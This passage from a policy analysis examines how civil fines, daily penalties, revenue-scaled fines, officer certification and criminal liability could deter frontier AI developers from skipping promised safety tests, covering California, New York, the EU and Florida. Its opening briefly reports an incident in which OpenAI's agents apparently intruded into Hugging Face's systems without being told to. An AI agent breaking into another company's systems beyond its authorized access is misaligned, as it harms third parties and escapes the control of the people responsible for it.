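If violating a framework were a crime, each case would take more work, because a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what a particular executive knew. The evidence would be mostly emails and colleagues' testimony, and the executive could refuse to testify.

The Hugging Face hack would be even harder to prosecute. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, it would probably have broken the federal law against computer hacking. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agents to break into another company. A prosecutor would have to find a person who intended the intrusion, while Bonta can win his unfair competition claim without showing that anyone did.

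Prosecutors do have some advantages. With a search warrant, investigators can seize records instead of waiting for a company to hand them over, which would have helped Bonta if his account of OpenAI's responses is accurate. Prosecutors can also offer a junior employee leniency for testifying against her boss. District attorneys could bring cases too, so enforcement wouldn't depend entirely on one office, although few of them have staff who could understand a dispute about how to test an AI model.

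An attorney general with both civil and criminal powers can use them together. Florida's James Uthmeier sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the dangers of ChatGPT, after opening a separate criminal investigation into whether the chatbot had played a part in a mass shooting (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). But a second investigation with a higher standard of proof is unlikely to save money.

The exception would be a law that punished only lies in a signed certificate, like the perjury clause in early drafts of SB 1047. The prosecutor would start with a document, a date and a name, and wouldn't need an expert to show that the certificate was false if it described a test that never took place. Most of that benefit comes from the signature rather than the threat of prison, so it would help the attorney general in a civil case too. California could require a named officer to confirm each year that the company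 had run every test it promised.

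## Whether civil fines become a cost of doing business

A $1 million penalty is too small to deter a leading AI laboratory that cares only about money. On plausible assumptions, the laboratory could earn that much by releasing a model four hours early, so it could profit from breaking the law even if the attorney general were certain to win. The penalty is more likely to deter a company near the $500 million revenue threshold, and it is big enough to make almost any company publish the documents the laws require. Companies also have other reasons to obey, and some probably matter more than the penalty.

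### The arithmetic of a skipped test

Economists usually start from a simple condition, which Gary Becker made influential in 1968. If a company weighs only money, a fine deters it only if

p × F ≥ G

where F is the fine, p is the probability that the company will have to pay it, and G is what the company gains from the breach. For a frontier developer, p is the chance that the attorney general hears about the breach, decides to sue and wins.

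Suppose a developer has promised an outside test before each release, but the laboratory can't start until a week after the planned launch. The developer launches on time and has the test done a week late. Companies don't publish what an extra week is worth, so assume the new model raises the developer's revenue by 10 percent and the developer keeps half of the increase after paying to run the model.

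A company with revenue of $500 million a year would gain about $500,000 from the extra week. According to press reports in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year. At $50 billion a year, the extra week would be worth about $50 million.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the smaller company's annual revenue, or about 17 hours of revenue. For the larger company, it is 0.002 percent, or about ten minutes. The table shows how much earlier each company would have to release the model for its gain to equal the expected penalty.

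| Chance of paying | Expected penalty | Company with $500 million revenue | Company with $50 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million | 14 days | 3.4 hours |
| 50% | $500,000 | 7 days | 1.7 hours |
| 10% | $100,000 | 34 hours | 20 minutes |
| 1% | $10,000 | 3.4 hours | 2 minutes |

The smaller company would wait a week for the test if it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of paying the penalty. The larger company would never wait, because even if the new model raised its revenue by only 1 percent, the week would be worth $5 million, five times the maximum penalty.

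The penalty could also be much lower than the maximum. Under the clause in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), the amount depends on "the severity of the violation", and a court might not consider a week's delay very severe if it caused no harm.

Better enforcement would deter only the smaller company. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If such a unit raised the chance of a penalty from 10 to 50 percent, the expected cost would rise from $100,000 to $500,000. The larger company would still earn that back in under two hours.

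Lawyers disagree about whether these sums are large. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls $1 million "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage companies to comply, while Berman and Oberfield call New York's penalties "modest". Both views are reasonable, because some duties cost much more to meet than others. A $1 million penalty is enough to make a company publish a framework, since not writing one might save only a few hundred thousand dollars and would almost certainly be noticed. It is not enough when obeying the law would delay a valuable product and a breach would be hard to detect.

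### How many violations a court would count

The maximum applies to each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts them.

A court might count each document or statement as a separate violation. If the developer skipped the test, left required information out of its model report and falsely announced that the model had passed, the attorney general could argue for three violations and $3 million. She would need 50 violations to match the larger company's $50 million gain, and 500 if the company thought it had a 10 percent chance of paying.

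Alternatively, the court might count each day that the model was on sale without the test as a separate violation. A week would then cost up to $7 million. But SB 53 doesn't mention days, whereas Proposition 65 sets its maximum penalty by the day. The draft Great American AI Act did too, at up to $1 million a day, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A developer could fairly argue that California's legislators would have written "per day" if they had meant it.

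A penalty of $1 million a day would easily deter the smaller company, which gains about $70,000 a day from the early release. The larger company gains about $7 million a day, so it would still profit after paying the penalty. The total penalty would exceed its gain from the extra week only if the violation continued long afterward, for example because the company never ran the test. Even if the penalty were certain, the violation would have to last 50 days.

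### Penalties that grow with the company

SB 1047 capped its penalties at 10 and 30 percent of the cost of computing power. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes these penalties as "steep".

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission gained this power in August 2026.

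The next table applies each rule to the two companies. It assumes that the larger one spent $1 billion on computing power to train its model and the smaller one spent just over $100 million, the minimum for SB 1047 to cover a new model. Each percentage is how likely a company would have to be to pay the maximum penalty for the expected penalty to equal its gain from the extra week.

| Rule | Larger company: maximum | Chance needed | Smaller company: maximum | Chance needed |
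|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Impossible | $1 million | 50% |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | Impossible | $3 million | 17% |
| $1 million a day for a week | $7 million | Impossible | $7 million | 7% |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | 50% | $10 million | 5% |
| SB 1047, later violation | $300 million | 17% | $30 million | 2% |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | €15 million | 3% |

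Only penalties that grow with the company could deter the larger developer. But SB 1047's figures are misleading for this example, because the developer would have owed nothing if the late test hurt nobody and created no imminent danger.

Revenue is also a better basis for fines than training cost. A company that trains a model cheaply and sells it widely has a lot to gain from an early release, but a fine of 10 percent of its computing bill might be small. A well-funded start-up, however, may have no revenue on which to base a fine. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million covers that case.

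European regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4 percent of annual revenue, but the largest so far, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1 percent. Even a proportionally much larger fine may not alarm investors. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9 percent of its revenue for the previous year, for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. Facebook's shares rose when the news came out. Investors had expected a large fine and may have been relieved that the regulator hadn't changed how Facebook made its money.

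### When a fine becomes a price

Becker's condition assumes that a small fine at worst has no effect. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found that such a fine could make behaviour worse.

"A Fine Is a Price" studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late a teacher had to stay behind. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least 10 minutes late. The other four introduced no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

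In the centres with the fine, the average number of late arrivals per week rose from 8 before the fine to about 16 while the fine applied. The number didn't fall when the fine ended, and averaged about 19 over the last four weeks. In the other centres, it stayed between 8 and 10 throughout.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information. The contract didn't say what would happen to a parent who was often late, so parents had reason to fear something worse than a small charge, such as losing their place. Once the centre announced a fine, they concluded it was the worst that could happen. The fine was also cheaper than a babysitter, who charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

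Something similar could happen with AI developers. Before SB 53, a developer that broke a safety promise couldn't know what the consequences would be. If its executives came to believe that the worst consequence was a $1 million penalty, they might break promises more readily. But they should have learned from Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI that a developer could owe much more under other laws.

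The study covered only ten centres and mild misbehaviour, and every late parent was certain to pay. The researchers thought a very large fine would probably have stopped parents coming late. They also had only weekly totals for each centre. Gneezy and Rustichini tried to address this in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) by collecting more detailed data.

A French city got the opposite result when it fined parents for late pick-ups. It had first consulted parents and explained how lateness burdened staff. It based the fine on the parents' income and the length of the delay, and could exclude a child as a last resort. A fine is less likely to look like a price if it rises with the offender's means and a harsher penalty can follow. SB 53's penalty has neither feature.

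### How companies respond to penalties

Research on companies is more encouraging about fines. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine cut the rate of violations across a state by about two-thirds over the following year, while sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. Most of the improvement came from mills other than the one fined, whose managers had apparently decided that the regulator was serious.

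California could see a similar effect the first time Bonta collects a penalty under SB 53, whatever the amount. But the paper mills had to file regular reports on their pollution, so a regulator could see violations in the figures. Nobody routinely checks whether AI developers keep their promises. The few large frontier developers also follow one another closely and can work out that a $1 million penalty matters little to them.

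Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues (2016) reviewed many studies of corporate crime in *What Works?*. They found little reliable effect from punishment or new laws used alone, and better results from combinations of measures such as inspections, advice and sanctions. The evidence therefore doesn't suggest that making a breach a crime would be enough to solve the problem.

### What a breach costs besides the fine

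Defenders of the current laws can argue that p × F leaves out most of what a company stands to lose. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, for example, mentions the loss of public goodwill.

How much a penalized company's reputation suffers appears to depend on whom it has wronged. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin examined 585 companies that American regulators had pursued for misleading accounts. The companies lost over 7.5 times as much from reputational damage as from all legal penalties combined. But in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that polluting companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which leaves little sign of reputational damage.

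The usual explanation is that investors and customers punish a company for cheating them, and care less when it harms strangers. Skipping a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons mostly endangers strangers. Subscribers who like the product might not care much, as Facebook's users mostly didn't. An AI lab caught faking test results would probably suffer more, because its business customers would wonder what else it had lied about.

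A penalty case can also help other people sue. If the attorney general proves in court that a developer skipped a test, the developer might not be allowed to dispute that finding when someone hurt by the model later sues for negligence. In 1979 the US Supreme Court let shareholders of Parklane Hosiery rely on a finding that the Securities and Exchange Commission had won against the company. But developers can avoid this by settling without admitting anything, which is easy when the penalty is only $1 million.

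Other state lawsuits are a more immediate threat to developers. Eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. A developer that violates its framework may give states useful evidence for such suits, although they concern harm to children and deception of adults rather than catastrophic risk.

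Customers and insurers could add pressure to comply. A bank buying access to a model could require the developer to promise that it had followed its framework, and cancel the contract if it hadn't. An insurer could ask about past violations before covering a developer, much as they already ask companies about their computer security. This is mostly a prediction for now, and the pressure would work only if someone had discovered the violation.

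Company law gives executives another reason not to treat the penalty as a price. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have held that directors may not knowingly have a company break the law, even when it's profitable. A memo comparing the $1 million penalty with the value of an early launch would be strong evidence against directors who acted on it. Shareholders could sue them on the company's behalf, and Delaware doesn't let companies exempt directors from damages for acting in bad faith. But such suits are hard to win, and shareholders who profited from the launch have little reason to bring one. The threat of a suit probably deters executives more from openly choosing to break the law than from interpreting a vague framework in their own favour.

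### Whether harsher penalties would reduce disclosure

Much larger penalties would encourage developers to promise less in the frameworks they write for themselves. But the EU's AI Act itself requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so they can't escape that duty by promising less. A legislature could likewise require a few important safety tests, with high penalties for skipping them and lower ones for breaking voluntary promises.

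Engineers may also be less candid about a near miss if reporting it could lead to a large fine for their employer. American aviation deals with this problem by offering leniency. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, provided there was no crime or accident. An AI law could likewise reduce penalties for developers that promptly report their own mistakes and heavily punish concealment.

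### What personal criminal liability would add

A company can decide that breaking the law is worth the money, but the executive who makes the decision would find it much harder to accept a prison sentence. The company could pay the executive's legal bills, and perhaps a fine, but the executive would have to serve the sentence. Suppose the chief technology officer of the larger company owns 0.1 percent of it. Her share of the $50 million gain is $50,000, and very few people would risk even a 1 percent chance of two years in prison for that.

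The best argument for personal criminal liability is that its severity doesn't depend on the size of the company. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.002% for one with $50 billion, but two years in jail are about as bad for an executive at either.

Punishment would probably be less likely, however, because a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what an executive knew. A careful executive might avoid asking whether anyone had run the test. For many crimes, American courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as a kind of knowledge, but a busy executive can easily claim she didn't think to ask.

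Criminal liability can also fall on the wrong person. The chief executive may set a launch date that leaves no time for testing, while a head of safety signs the paperwork. If the law punishes whoever signs, the head of safety risks prosecution over a schedule they had little power to change, and good candidates may refuse the job. Staff who fear prosecution may also stop writing down their doubts, which would make it harder for the company to find out what went wrong.

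Britain has tried both broad and narrow criminal liability for senior managers. Since 2016, it has been a crime for a senior banker to make a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail, and nobody has been convicted of it. The narrower offense is in the Online Safety Act of 2023, which lets the regulator require an internet company to name a senior manager responsible for answering a demand for information. If the company doesn't comply and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent that, she can be prosecuted.

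The narrower approach suits frontier AI better. Making it a crime to violate a framework would give executives a strong reason to make the framework meaningless. Making it a crime to knowingly give the state false test results, or to hide results it had asked for, wouldn't discourage honest promises. It would also avoid most of the dispute over SB 1047's perjury clause. Legislators would still need someone to check the results, because otherwise dishonest executives would have little fear of being caught.

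### New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who co-sponsored the original RAISE Act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much tougher bill, RAISE Act 2.0, in late October 2026. A developer would owe up to $1 million a day for a first violation and up to $3 million a day for later ones. PYMNTS, a business news site, calculates that a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days.

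The existing act also has maximums of $1 million and $3 million, but they apply to each violation, however long it lasts. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, but the sponsors won the higher figure in the 2025 negotiations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York already allows daily penalties under its new ban on AI chatbot toys, which sets a maximum of $15,000 a day for each violation, as Engadget's *New York state bans AI chatbot toys for kids* reports.

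In the example of the week-long delay, the larger company could owe $7 million for a first violation and $21 million for a repeat, both less than its $50 million gain. The daily penalties would work better against continuing violations, such as refusing to publish a framework or never running a promised test.

The bill's other provisions would probably do more. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that state-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Like Illinois's audits, these evaluations would make the attorney general more likely to hear about a missing test. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that supports the bill, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as the companies' own researchers, or the companies could "run circles around them".

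The attorney general could also ask a court to stop dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's release in New York. Such an order reduces the gain from breaking the law, so it can deter a company rich enough to ignore the penalty. The developer could still sell the model in other states, but it wouldn't want to lose the many large banks and law firms in New York as customers.

The state's new AI office could also limit the computing power that developers use for training or automated research, if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. A limit could cost a laboratory far more than $3 million a day. But much of that computing happens outside New York, so a developer would probably argue in court that the state had no power over it.

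PYMNTS also reports that a senior officer would have to certify a developer's filings. This could expose the officer to prosecution even without a new perjury clause, because New York already makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains false information. The certificate would make it easier to prove who vouched for the filing.

New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the AI office, already has a similar rule. Each year, banks and insurers must either certify that they materially complied with the department's cybersecurity rules or admit that they didn't. The chief executive and the head of information security both sign. Because the form allows them to admit a failure, honest officers at a company that has fallen short don't have to choose between lying and refusing to sign. Requiring the chief executive's signature also makes it harder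 to leave the risk with a junior colleague.

The bill would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they had little revenue. They would have to report every three months on how far they had automated their own research, and within 72 hours if that automation or a model's risk increased significantly. They would also have to assess risks every 90 days, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*.

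On November 2 the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee. New York's two-year legislative session closes at the end of 2026, so if the bill doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

### Florida's proposal on chatbot crimes

A 2026 proposal by Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, would let courts impose criminal penalties on AI companies themselves when their chatbots are involved in crimes. According to FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, the sanctions could include large fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and, in some cases, suspension of the business after a conviction. Uthmeier said the legislation was at an early stage.

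A criminal fine on a company has the same weakness as a civil one, and the state has to meet a higher standard of proof to collect it. The other sanctions are more threatening. A week's suspension would cost a company with $50 billion in annual revenue nearly $1 billion. A monitor could report later violations to the court, which would make punishment for them more likely.

Prosecutors might hesitate to ask for a suspension. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron case, and the firm collapsed. Tens of thousands of employees, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron, had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Since the firm's collapse, prosecutors have often agreed to drop charges against large companies that pay a fine and reform. A company that expects such a deal may treat it as another business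 cost.

Uthmeier would also have to settle whose state of mind counts. American companies are usually guilty of a crime because an employee committed it at work, at least partly to benefit the company. A chatbot isn't an employee, and it is unclear whether it could legally have intent. In his current criminal investigation of OpenAI, Uthmeier is looking at what executives knew about the chatbot's behaviour and why they designed it as they did. That approach is closer to ordinary criminal law than blaming a company for the chatbot's words alone.

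The proposal has a different purpose from the frontier safety laws, which penalise a developer for breaking safety duties even if nobody has been hurt. Uthmeier is responding to crimes with known victims, such as the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. He says the gunman asked ChatGPT about weapons, ammunition and when the campus would be busiest. His proposal could also apply to social media companies, whether or not they train powerful models. A developer that skipped a biological weapons test would apparently commit no offence under the proposal unless its chatbot then played a part in a crime.
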